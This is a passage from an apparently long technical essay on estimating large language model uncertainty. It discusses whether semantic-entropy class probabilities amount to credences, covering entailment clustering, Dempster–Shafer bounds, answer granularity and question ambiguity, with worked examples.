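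Estimating semantic entropy by sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, according to Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. Ciosek and colleagues' estimator matched the detection performance of earlier ones with 59% of the samples, partly because it draws more samples for hard questions and fewer for easy ones. Kossen and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether semantic entropy is high or low. Once trained, the probe needs no repeated sampling, but it worked less well than full sampling and doesn't indicate which answer is probable.

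### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

One mistake by the entailment model can change a class probability more than any choice of estimator. Separating "It's Paris" from "Paris" lowers the leading class's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, while merging "London" with "Paris" raises it to 1. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage.

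The procedure also assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Without this, comparing a new answer with just one member of a class is unreliable, and a model's judgments may not be transitive. Suppose a model treats two heights for Everest as the same if they differ by no more than one metre. If the first sample is "8,849 metres", then "8,848 metres" and "8,850 metres" both join its class. If "8,848 metres" comes first, "8,850 metres" starts a new class. The class probabilities then depend on the order of the samples.

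Hoche and colleagues argue that comparing answers is the weakest part of these methods, and that researchers have worked mostly on the steps after it. They collected pairs of answers that should be easy for existing tools to compare, and later ran the same pairs through their own comparison model. The table gives average similarity scores, where 1 means the answers have the same meaning.

| Pair of answers | Should match? | Existing tool | Trained comparison |
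|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answer | Yes | 0.29 (entailment model) | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | 0.27 (entailment model) | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 (sentence encoder) | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answer with the same last four words | No | 0.87 (model's own activations) | 0.35 |

The first row includes pairs like "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average is low partly because the pairs chosen were extreme. The longer answer also often adds a fact, such as a date, so it entails the shorter answer but not the reverse. The third row concerns sentence encoders, which turn each text into a vector so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. An encoder scores "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859" as close to the same sentence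 with Alfred Wallace in place of Darwin, although the two contradict each other, because they share a subject and nearly all their words.

To compare answers better, Hoche and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 3,160 questions ten times each, and a larger model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer. They then trained an encoder to place two correct answers close together and a wrong answer to the same question further away. The encoder reads the question along with each answer. This training treats all correct answers to a question as having the same meaning. In one example, the encoder also gave a similarity of 0.98 to two wordings of the false claim that Madrid is the capital of France, so it had not simply learned to group true answers.

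Hoche and colleagues put the new comparison into seven existing methods and tested them on six other models, including some that answer questions about images. It improved 120 of 126 results. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. Semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The 0.61 is far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. This may be partly because Hoche and colleagues didn't limit the length of answers and used the older entailment model, whereas Farquhar and colleagues asked for single sentences and had GPT-3.5 judge them.

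These gains are good evidence that how answers are compared limits error detection, but weaker evidence that the resulting classes are correct. Hoche and colleagues put answers in the same class if their similarity is above 0.5. After training, the average similarity is 0.57 for a sentence and its bare answer and 0.45 for contradictory copies. Both averages are close to the threshold, so the tool probably misplaces many such pairs. When they raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 for the counting version of semantic entropy, AUROC kept rising, from 0.656 to 0.751. Yet a threshold of 0.7 would separate a sentence from its bare answer if their similarity were average. A threshold that is good at finding errors may therefore split answers that mean the same, which lowers their class probability.

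### Graded sameness

Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without classes. It starts from a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of sampled answers, so two answers can be related without being equivalent. Hoche and colleagues give the formulas. $W$ is the table of similarities, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each answer's total similarity to the sample, and $t$ sets how strongly similarity counts:

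$$L = D - W \qquad K = \frac{e^{-tL}}{\text{Tr}(e^{-tL})} \qquad H = -\text{Tr}(K \ln K)$$

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $K$ has eigenvalues that are never negative and sum to 1, and $H$ is their ordinary entropy. With two answers of similarity $w$, the eigenvalues are:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2tw}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^{-2tw}}{1+e^{-2tw}}$$

For $t = 1$, two unrelated answers give eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.73 and 0.27 and an entropy of 0.58. Two answers with a similarity of 1 give eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.12 and an entropy of 0.37. The entropy in this last case approaches zero only as $t$ grows.

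*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a more fine-grained measure of uncertainty, but it provides no number that could be a credence. The 0.88 describes what the two answers have in common rather than either answer alone, and no entry in the calculation is the probability that the model names Paris.

Another graded approach keeps the classes but lets each answer belong partly to several. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, illustrate it with ten answers to a question about the capital of Australia, nine naming Sydney and one naming Canberra. Their method divides each answer between the two classes in proportion to its similarity to each, which gives the Sydney class a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.9.

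That small change depends on an unrealistic similarity. The method converts the cosine similarity of two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1, into $(1 + \cos)/2$. If all answers naming the same city have the same vector, a weight of 0.87 requires the Sydney and Canberra vectors to point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.92. Hoche and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.91 for contradictory answers. At that value, each Sydney answer would count 51% towards Sydney and 49% towards Canberra, and the final weights would be 0.51 and 0.49, almost eliminating the nine-to-one majority. Such weights depend on how similar the answers are as well as how often the model gives them, so they are not class probabilities.

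### Whose standard of sameness

Nearly all of this work relies on something other than the tested model to determine which answers mean the same. Kuhn and colleagues used an entailment model trained on sentence pairs written and labelled by people. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to group the answers of Llama, Falcon and Mistral models, and found that its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. Hoche and colleagues describe their comparison as drawn from a language model's own answers, but the labels came from a second model with access to reference answers. They then applied the result to six further models. Raveendran and colleagues group answers by their vectors and set how tight the groups must be by testing several settings and keeping the one with the highest AUROC, so their standard of sameness depends partly on which grouping best predicts mistakes.

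An outside standard is appropriate if the aim is to tell users how far to trust an answer, because a user learns the same thing from "Paris" as from "It's Paris", whatever happens inside the model. Attributing a credence to the model requires more, because the class of answers is supposed to correspond to one proposition that the model believes to some degree.

Suppose a model asked for the boiling point of water at sea level answers "100 °C" with probability 0.5, "212 °F" with probability 0.4 and "90 °C" with probability 0.1. An outside judge counts the first two as the same answer and reports a probability of 0.9. But if the model usually denies that 100 °C and 212 °F are the same temperature, and rejects one after asserting the other, it treats them as incompatible. The 0.9 is then the probability that the model gives an answer the judge counts as right, and the model probably doesn't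 have a credence of 0.9 in any proposition.

Using the model to classify its own answers by meaning would avoid this problem but create another. Suppose a model gives the cause of measles as "a virus" (0.6) or "a bacterium" (0.4) and classifies the two answers as having the same meaning. They then form a single class with a probability of 1, but it is unclear which proposition that class expresses. The model's classifications are also outputs, which can change with the prompt and the sampling settings.

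People also rely on an outside standard when they attribute beliefs to one another. They decide what a friend believes without first asking the friend whether "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. On the behaviourist view, credences are part of a summary of a person's choices, so it may be acceptable for an interpreter to choose the classes as long as the summary fits the behaviour. On the mentalist view, the classes also have to match distinctions that exist in the model.

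Kossen and colleagues' probes provide some evidence that it does. They argue that semantic entropy should be easier to read from a model's activations than the truth of its answers, because semantic entropy is an inherent property of the model, while truth depends on the world. Their probes could predict whether entropy was high or low even from activations just before the first token of the answer, although outside models had grouped the answers by meaning. However, a probe might succeed by recognizing features of hard questions, even if the activations don't contain a probability for each meaning.

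A more direct check would be to group the same samples twice, once by the outside judge's standard and once by the model's own. If both standards group "Paris" with "It's Paris" and keep "London" separate, the class probability is 0.9 under either. In the boiling-point example the standards disagree, so the same answers give a class probability of 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other.

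## Answers at different levels of detail

If a woman was born in Paris, both "Paris" and "France" are right answers to "Where was she born?" They differ in meaning, so they belong in separate meaning classes. But they don't exclude each other, because being born in Paris entails being born in France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.40, "France" with 0.30, "Lyon" with 0.10, "Europe" with 0.05 and "Berlin" with 0.15, where each number includes all the wordings of that answer.

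If these class probabilities were credences, the model would be more confident that she was born in Paris than that she was born in France. That is incoherent, since a proposition can't be more probable than one it entails. Finding more synonyms for "France" wouldn't help, because the 0.30 already covers them. It leaves out the probability of "Paris" and "Lyon", which differ in meaning from "France" but each entail that she was born there.

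The problem is older than language models. Breck, Burger and colleagues pointed out in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* that "Virginia", "the United States" and "Earth" are all correct answers to "Where was George Washington born?", though only "Virginia" is much use.

### Lower and upper bounds

An answer can entail a proposition, rule it out or leave it open. The table sorts the five answers in this way for two propositions:

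| Answer | Probability | "Born in France" | "Born in Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | entails it | entails it |
| France | 0.30 | entails it | leaves it open |
| Lyon | 0.10 | entails it | rules it out |
| Europe | 0.05 | leaves it open | leaves it open |
| Berlin | 0.15 | rules it out | rules it out |

Adding up the probabilities of the answers that entail a proposition gives a lower bound on its probability. Also including the answers that leave it open gives an upper bound. For "born in France", the lower bound is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.80, and including "Europe" gives an upper bound of 0.85. For "born in Paris", the bounds are 0.40 and 0.75.

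These bounds respect entailment. Neither bound can be lower for France than for Paris, because every answer that entails "born in Paris" also entails "born in France", and every answer compatible with Paris is compatible with France. However, the bounds on different cities are not independent. Lyon could have as much as 0.45 and Paris as much as 0.75, but not at the same time, because both upper bounds include the same 0.35 from "France" and "Europe".

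The gap would remain even if we knew the exact probability of every string, because "France" doesn't name a city. The bounds in earlier sections, by contrast, were loose because some strings were missing from the list or the sample.

### Belief and plausibility

The same arithmetic appears in Dempster–Shafer theory, a theory of evidence that the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s. Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* starts with a probability distribution over one set, whose members can each correspond to several members of a second set. In the example, the first set contains the model's answers and the second contains possible birthplaces. "Paris" corresponds to one city, and "France" to every town in the country.

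The theory distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities. *InfoGatherer* (2026), which applies it to evidence from documents and users' replies, gives the two standard formulas. Here $m(B)$ is the mass on the set $B$:

$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B) \qquad\qquad \text{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \varnothing} m(B)$$

The belief in $A$ is the total mass on all sets inside $A$, and the plausibility of $A$ is the total mass on all sets that overlap $A$. If the masses are the model's answer probabilities, "born in France" has a belief of 0.80 and a plausibility of 0.85.

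Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, illustrates the idea with a detective who has six suspects and a witness who saw a woman leave the building. The testimony supports the set of female suspects without favouring any one of them. In ordinary probability theory, the detective must still divide that support among the individual women, but in Dempster–Shafer theory the detective can assign it to the set as a whole. A hedged answer such as "Paris or Lyon" can likewise be represented as mass on a set of two cities.

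The belief in a proposition and the belief in its negation can therefore add up to less than 1. In the example, the belief in "born in Paris" is 0.40 and the belief in "not born in Paris" is 0.25, from "Lyon" and "Berlin". The other 0.35 supports neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* uses two coins to explain why this is useful. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a belief of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails. Someone who knows nothing about a misshapen ancient coin can have a belief of 0 in each, but a belief of 1 that it will land on one or the other.

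It is disputed which of these numbers is the degree of belief. According to the encyclopedia, one can read belief and plausibility as the ends of an interval of probabilities that a person assigns. Smith instead proposes that the belief function itself represents a person's degrees of belief, which would give the model a degree of belief of 0.40 in Paris and 0.25 in its negation. Under probabilism, a credence in Paris is a single number that sums to 1 with the credence in its negation. That number could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.75, and the answers alone don't determine it.

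### Why a speaker says "France"

Treating the probability mass on "France" as ignorance of the town assumes that the speaker would have named the town if they knew it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that Grice's principle of being as informative as necessary can conflict with his principle of not saying things without enough evidence. In a Sacramento State teaching page's example of this conflict, someone planning to visit a friend asks where the friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". Since a visitor needs the town, the reply suggests that the speaker doesn't know it. But someone at a party who says that a colleague comes from France may know the colleague's street.

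A language model learns from text of both kinds. Suppose it answers by settling on a birthplace with a probability equal to its credence, then choosing how much detail to give. Two very different models could then produce the five probabilities in the table:

- One has a credence of 0.75 in Paris, 0.10 in Lyon and 0.15 in Berlin. It often says "France" or "Europe" when it has settled on Paris.
- The other has a credence of 0.40 in Paris, 0.45 in Lyon and 0.15 in Berlin. It often says "France" or "Europe" when it has settled on Lyon.

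The bounds are correct for both models, but the gap between the bounds doesn't measure doubt about the city. A model that is certain the city is Paris but names only the country 60% of the time would have bounds of 0.40 and 1.

Dividing the 0.35 among the cities in proportion to the specific answers would put Paris at about 0.67. That may be too high, because people may be more likely to name a birthplace that listeners will recognize, in which case "France" would be evidence for a small town.

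Detailed answers can mislead too. When Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year was right, but the model probably had little information about the day. Because each of these answers gives an exact day, the lower and upper bounds are equal for every date, and the model would have no ignorance on a Dempster–Shafer reading.

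Asking for a fixed level of detail, as in "In which city was she born?", makes most answers exclude one another. Yona and colleagues suggest changing questions in this way but warn that the new question may have different answers. Asking for a city also pushes a model that knows only the country to guess. The probabilities of individual cities may then mean little, but adding up those of the French cities could still give a reasonable estimate of the probability that she was born in France.

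### Nested answers in meaning classes

Because "France" doesn't entail "Paris", two-way entailment clustering puts the five answers into five classes, with an entropy of 1.39. Merging the three French answers would lower the entropy to 0.61. The method treats "Paris" and "France" as a disagreement, just as it does "Paris" and "Berlin".

The comparison model that Hoche and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect answers can err in the opposite direction. If the woman was born in Paris and the judge accepts both levels of detail, the model should group "Paris" with "France" and keep "Lyon" separate. The combined class would have a probability of 0.70, which is below the lower bound of 0.80 for France and equals the probability of Paris only if every "France" answer stands for Paris.

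Nested answers can also make the classes depend on the order of the samples, as the heights of Everest did. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) uses a version of the procedure in which the first answer in each class represents the whole class.

Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.40 for Paris takes the form "Paris, France", and that the entailment model wrongly treats this wording as equivalent to "France" as well as to "Paris". The result then depends on which of the three answers comes first:

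| First answer | Resulting classes |
|---|---|
| Paris | Paris 0.40, France 0.30 |
| France | Paris 0.30, France 0.40 |
| Paris, France | one class with 0.70 |

*HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, avoids this by comparing all the answers before forming any classes. It then merges each chain of answers linked by two-way entailment into one class. The order of the answers no longer matters, but a single mistaken link is enough to merge "Paris" with "France" whatever the order.

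Order may matter little for detecting errors. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tested this on computer programs, grouped by whether they do the same thing. Using two models and 100 problems in each of two programming languages, it shuffled the ten programs sampled for each problem ten times and recomputed three uncertainty scores. Scores from different orders correlated above 0.94 in 10 of the 12 settings and above 0.82 in all of them. However, one of the three scores doesn't depend on order by design, and a stable score for a whole sample doesn't guarantee stable class probabilities.

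### Keeping the direction of entailment

Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, object to similarity scores that are the same in both directions. Their method draws an arrow from each answer to every other answer, weighted by the probability that the first entails the second. Let $A$ be the table of these weights and $D$ a diagonal matrix with the total of each row. The uncertainty score comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a matrix $L$:

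$$L = I - D^{-1}A \qquad\qquad U = \sum_k \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

The score behaves like a count of different meanings. Two identical answers score 1 and two unrelated answers score 2. Suppose "Paris" entails "France" with probability 1 and "France" entails "Paris" with probability 0.1. The score is then 1.41, compared with 1.29 if we first average the two directions. (Da and colleagues also add a measure of shared words, which this example omits.)

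*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) places the method among those that compute uncertainty from the structure of a graph. Like semantic entropy, the method produces one number for the whole sample and no probability for any individual answer. But the arrows in its graph show which answers entail which, and this is the information needed for the lower bounds. Entailment models also label contradictions, which would give the upper bounds.

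An outside entailment model's labels may not match how the tested model treats entailment. Liu, Trager and colleagues, in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, instead infer the direction of entailment from the tested model's own probabilities. They sample texts that could follow either of two sentences, score how well each text follows each sentence, and keep the lower score for each text. If these lower scores are closer to the scores for one sentence, they take that sentence to be entailed by the other. The test always gives a direction, so it can't show that two sentences are unrelated.

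### Scoring answers at several levels

Standard tests compare a model's answer with reference answers at one level of detail, usually the finest. Yona and colleagues proposed GRANOLA QA, which lists correct answers from fine to coarse, such as "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England" for the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis. A model's answer counts as accurate if it matches any of them. It also gets an informativeness score of $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, where $i$ is the level it matches and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for coarseness. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three levels score 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

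Yona and colleagues built the test by giving Google's PaLM 2-L descriptions of people and places from the database Wikidata and having it write coarser answers to existing questions. This produced 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. In a manual check of 124 questions, every answer was correct, but 6% were trivial, such as "a music label" when the question asked which label represents a singer, and 9% were at the wrong level of detail.

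They also introduced a method called DRAG, which samples several answers and uses a language model to extract what they have in common. It reduces the three dates for Mark Bils to "1958". DRAG looks for the most detailed proposition that every sampled answer entails, so that proposition's lower bound in the sample is 1.

Counting coarser answers as correct raised accuracy by only about 5 points for ordinary answers but by nearly 20 for DRAG. With ordinary decoding, PaLM 2-M was wrong 50% of the time and gave a correct but coarser answer 5% of the time. DRAG reduced errors to 35–37% and raised the share of correct but coarser answers to 20%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" reduced errors about as much, but it declined to answer 20% of the questions, compared with 7% for DRAG. For obscure people and places, accuracy at the finest level fell steeply, but accuracy stopped falling when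 answers at any level of detail counted as correct, because the models could often still give a correct coarser answer.

A similarity score would barely have distinguished coarser correct answers from wrong ones. BLEURT, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, gave PaLM 2-L's coarser correct answers an average of 0.28 against the finest reference answer, compared with 0.26 for wrong answers and 0.83 for answers that matched the finest level.

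Yona and colleagues caution that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model might answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian. Such guesses are a problem for a test of knowledge but less of a problem for measuring credence, because a Russian-sounding name is a reason to have a higher credence that the answer is Russia.

### Measuring the level of detail

GRANOLA QA needs a list of correct answers for every question. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) measures the level of detail of any text without such a list. The method places words and phrases in a space where general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out. It combines the distance from the centre with comparisons to 999 fixed reference items. Scores go up to 100, and a higher score means less detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" raises the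 score to 40, and replacing it with "the United States" raises it to 55.

Granuscore correctly ordered 89.0% of pairs of answers to the same GRANOLA question by specificity, compared with 81.6% for GPT-4.1 mini and 51.5% for word count. It correctly ordered 83.8% of pairs drawn from all questions. But a more specific answer doesn't necessarily entail a less specific one. "Berlin" is more specific than "France" but rules it out, so Granuscore alone can't supply the bounds.

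Ellinger and colleagues also applied the measure, on which lower scores mean more specific, to models' answers to 16,689 questions. Wrong answers were slightly more specific than correct ones, averaging 66.0 compared with 69.6. This may be because questions that demand more detail are harder. The reference answers were also more specific for questions that models got wrong, averaging 45.8 compared with 59.4 for those they got right.

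### Training models to give coarser answers

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four models to set the level of detail in their answers. They used the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 well-known people. For each fact, they sampled 20 answers at temperature 1 and found the most detailed value that at least 16 of them supported, whether or not it was true. If the samples gave 20 different days in 1879, for example, the value would be "1879". They then trained the model to give that value, or "I don't know" if no value had enough support.

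They added questions on other subjects from GRANOLA QA. For these questions, they counted an answer at a given level of detail as known if the model gave it a higher average log probability per token than each of 20 wrong alternatives, and if the same held at every coarser level. The training target was the most detailed answer that passed.

Their main score gives 0 for no answer, −1 for a wrong answer and between 0 and 1 for a correct one, depending on how far it narrows the possibilities. For dates, the starting point is a span of 1,000 years, and an exact day scores 1. A correct year scores:

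$$\frac{\log(1000/1)}{\log(1000 \times 365)} \approx 0.54$$

A correct decade scores 0.36 and a correct century 0.18. The table gives average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. The fourth column gives the average when every answer is reduced to the same level of detail, chosen afterwards to give the model its best score.

| Model | Untrained | DRAG | Best fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
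| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Training improved all four models on dates, but the largest, Gemma, did better with DRAG or a fixed level than with training. On places, training improved the three smaller models but lowered Gemma's score from 19.2 to 16.5.

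Scoring answers at fixed levels of detail shows how much correct information the detailed answers contained. Cutting Ministral's dates down to the year raised their accuracy from 38.4% to 74.5%, so many of its wrong dates named the right year. Adding up the probability of all dates in that year would have counted these dates toward the correct year.

The trained models also gave coarser answers more often when the untrained model had been less confident, as measured by average log probability per token. The odds of a coarser answer were 1.3 to 11.3 times as high for the least confident quarter of answers as for the most confident quarter, depending on the model and dataset. However, the method didn't stop models from guessing. On one set of new questions, the untrained Gemma's answer was preferable in 1,103 cases, and in 916 of these the trained model had replaced "I don't know" with a wrong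 answer.

This kind of training makes it harder to recover a credence from the answers. Suppose that 15 of a model's 20 samples date Einstein's birth to 14 March 1879, two give other days in that year and three give other years. Before training, the estimated probabilities are 0.75 for the day and 0.85 for the year. The day is one sample short of the 16 needed, so the training target is "1879". A model that learned this perfectly would always answer "1879". The lower and upper bounds would then both be 1 for the year, but 0 and 1 for the day.

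## Strings that can express more than one proposition

The answer "Paris" expresses one proposition after "What is the capital of France?" and another after "Where was she born?" Adding up the probabilities of all the strings with a given meaning assumes that each string has only one meaning as an answer to the question. If a string still has two, its probability is divided between two propositions, and the string probability doesn't show how much belongs to each.

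### Where the other meanings come from

Short answers depend most on the question for their meaning. Breck and colleagues note that "ten thirty" can be a time or an amount of money, and the question "When does the train leave?" settles which. Software can also add ambiguity by ignoring capital letters. Judges marking answers to a question about the biggest producer of tungsten accepted "China" but not "china".

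Names can stay ambiguous even when the question is known. More than 20 places in the United States are called Rochester, so "Where is Rochester?" has many correct answers, each about a different town. Philosophers disagree about whether a shared name like "Alice" is one name with many bearers or many names that look alike, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names*. A language model produces the same string on either view.

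A question can also leave out a date or place. "Who was the governor of Michigan?" doesn't specify a year, so the answer "Gretchen Whitmer" expresses a different proposition for each year.

Such gaps are common in the questions people ask. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Google users. In the carefully checked part of the data, over half of the questions had more than one plausible answer. The table shows the main causes in a sample of 100 questions, some of which had several.

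| What is unclear | Share | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | In which season of *Grey's Anatomy* do Meredith and Derek marry? | 5 (informally), 7 (legally) |
| Which properties | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25, or 26 with a bonus episode |
| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have? | 69.5 (the father), 91.5 (the son) |
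| What kind of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group), Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| Which time | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | A different date for each season |

Many of these ambiguities are hard to notice. The question "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" seems clear unless one knows that the film premiered on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

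### Standing meaning and shared assumptions

Words such as "I", "here" and "now" change their reference with the speaker, place and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* distinguishes them from ambiguous words such as "bat", which have a few separate meanings fixed by convention. "I" has a single meaning but can refer to anyone who uses it. If Mary is a philosopher and John is not, "I am a philosopher" is true when she says it and false when he does.

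The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished a sentence's character from its content. The character is the sentence's standing meaning, which is the same for every speaker. It works as a function that takes a context, including a speaker, time and place, and returns a content, the proposition the sentence expresses in that context. We can't match a string's probability to a credence until we know the context. For example, a model might answer "Who is the prime minister now?" with the same name in January and in July, but the two answers express propositions about different dates.

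The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in *Assertion Revisited*, points out that facts determine both what a speaker says and whether what the speaker says is true. In one of his examples, a police officer tells a driver that her licence requires glasses. She replies, "I've got contacts", and the officer answers that he doesn't care who she knows. He has taken her sentence to express a different proposition from the one she meant.

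Stalnaker describes an assertion as a proposal to narrow down the possibilities that the participants in a conversation treat as open. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) gives the example of Betty and Barney, who have agreed that the day will be dry but not whether it will be warm enough to swim. When Betty says it will be warm enough, they drop the possibilities in which it is too cold. This works only if both know which proposition she asserted. The encyclopedia lists, as one of Stalnaker's principles, that an utterance should express the same proposition in every possibility still open.

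"She was born in Georgia" breaks this principle if the listener doesn't know whether the speaker means the country or the US state:

| | She was born in the country | She was born in the US state |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker means the country | true | false |
| The speaker means the state | false | true |

A listener who trusts the speaker completely can be certain that a sentence is true while doubting every proposition it might express. In this example, the listener may have a credence of only 0.5 in each birthplace.

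### False agreement and false doubt

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model twice where a certain wrestler was born. The model's reasoning mentions a childhood in Tbilisi in the first run and a childhood in Atlanta in the second, but both runs end with the answer "Georgia". Grouping the final answers by wording gives one class with a probability of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0. An entailment model that sees only the question and the final answers will also put them in one class. Grouping the answers by the place each one refers to gives two classes with a probability of 0.5 each and an entropy of 0.69.

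The same error can inflate a class probability. Suppose 80% of runs end with "Georgia" and 20% with "Armenia", but half of the "Georgia" runs refer to the state. Then the runs give the country a probability of only 0.4. The 0.8 is the probability of the proposition that the wrestler was born in one of the two Georgias, since both readings entail it, but few people would want a credence in that.

The opposite error occurs when different strings answer different readings of the question. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) uses the example "What is the capital of Georgia?" If a model answers "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" half the time, the entropy is again 0.69, just as it would be if the model were unsure which of two cities was the capital of a single country. But Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta of the state, so the model could have a credence of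 1 in both propositions.

Lee and colleagues call a question ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all be true on a single reading. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous by this definition, because "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all true on the same reading. They found 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but that do not meet this definition. One is about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, and its answers are a peak, a state and a country.

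One method for detecting ambiguity has a language model write up to ten answers to a question, then uses an entailment model to compare every pair. A classifier then examines the question and the pattern of contradictions. A single false answer contradicts the others but leaves them consistent with each other, while an ambiguous question produces contradictions throughout the set. This pattern isn't conclusive, because a model evenly divided between two answers to a clear question would also produce widespread contradictions.

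### One distribution for each reading

An earlier method separates the readings before measuring uncertainty. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proceed as follows:

1. Have a language model write several clarifications $c$ of the question $x$, such as "Georgia means the country".
2. Sample answers to each clarified question, group them by meaning and estimate a distribution over the answers $y$.
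3. Average the distributions, weighting each clarification by its probability:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_c q(c \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, c)$$

The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

$$H(q(y \mid x)) = I(y; c \mid x) + \sum_c q(c \mid x)\, H(q(y \mid x, c))$$

The first part, the mutual information between answer and clarification, measures how much the answers change from one reading to another. The second is the average entropy that remains once the reading is fixed. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the two readings of "Georgia" are equally likely:

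| Answer | Country | US state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Batumi | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Atlanta | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Savannah | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The average has an entropy of 1.11. Of this, 0.69 comes from the two readings and 0.41 from doubt within them.

Only the numbers in the middle columns, before averaging, could be credences. The 0.9 could be a credence that Tbilisi is the capital of the country, but the 0.45 is that number multiplied by the probability that "Georgia" means the country. If users nearly always meant the country, the average for Tbilisi would rise towards 0.9, even though the model had learned nothing new about Georgia. The averaged distribution is useful for predicting which answer the model will give, but not for finding its credences.

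Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions with GPT-3.5. The first part of the entropy separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.55 for ordinary semantic entropy. It reached 0.90 with the clarifications that people had written for AmbigQA, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right readings.

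### Specification-aware decomposition

Hou and colleagues treat the second part of the entropy as a rough measure of the model's lack of knowledge. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, object that it can be high even for a perfect model. "Will this fair coin land heads?" is a clear question, yet no amount of knowledge about the coin would make the answer certain. They therefore divide uncertainty into three parts, using several models $\theta$ as well as several possible intended questions $z$:

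$$H(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}\big[H(q_{z,\theta})\big]}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}\big[\text{KL}(q_{z,\theta} \,\|\, q_\theta)\big]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\text{KL}(q_\theta \,\|\, q)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $q_{z,\theta}$ is one model's distribution of answers to one intended question, $q_\theta$ is that model's average over the questions, and $q$ is the average over both questions and models. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The residual part is the uncertainty that remains within each model once the question is clear. The specification part measures how much the answers depend on what the user meant, and the epistemic part measures how much the models disagree.

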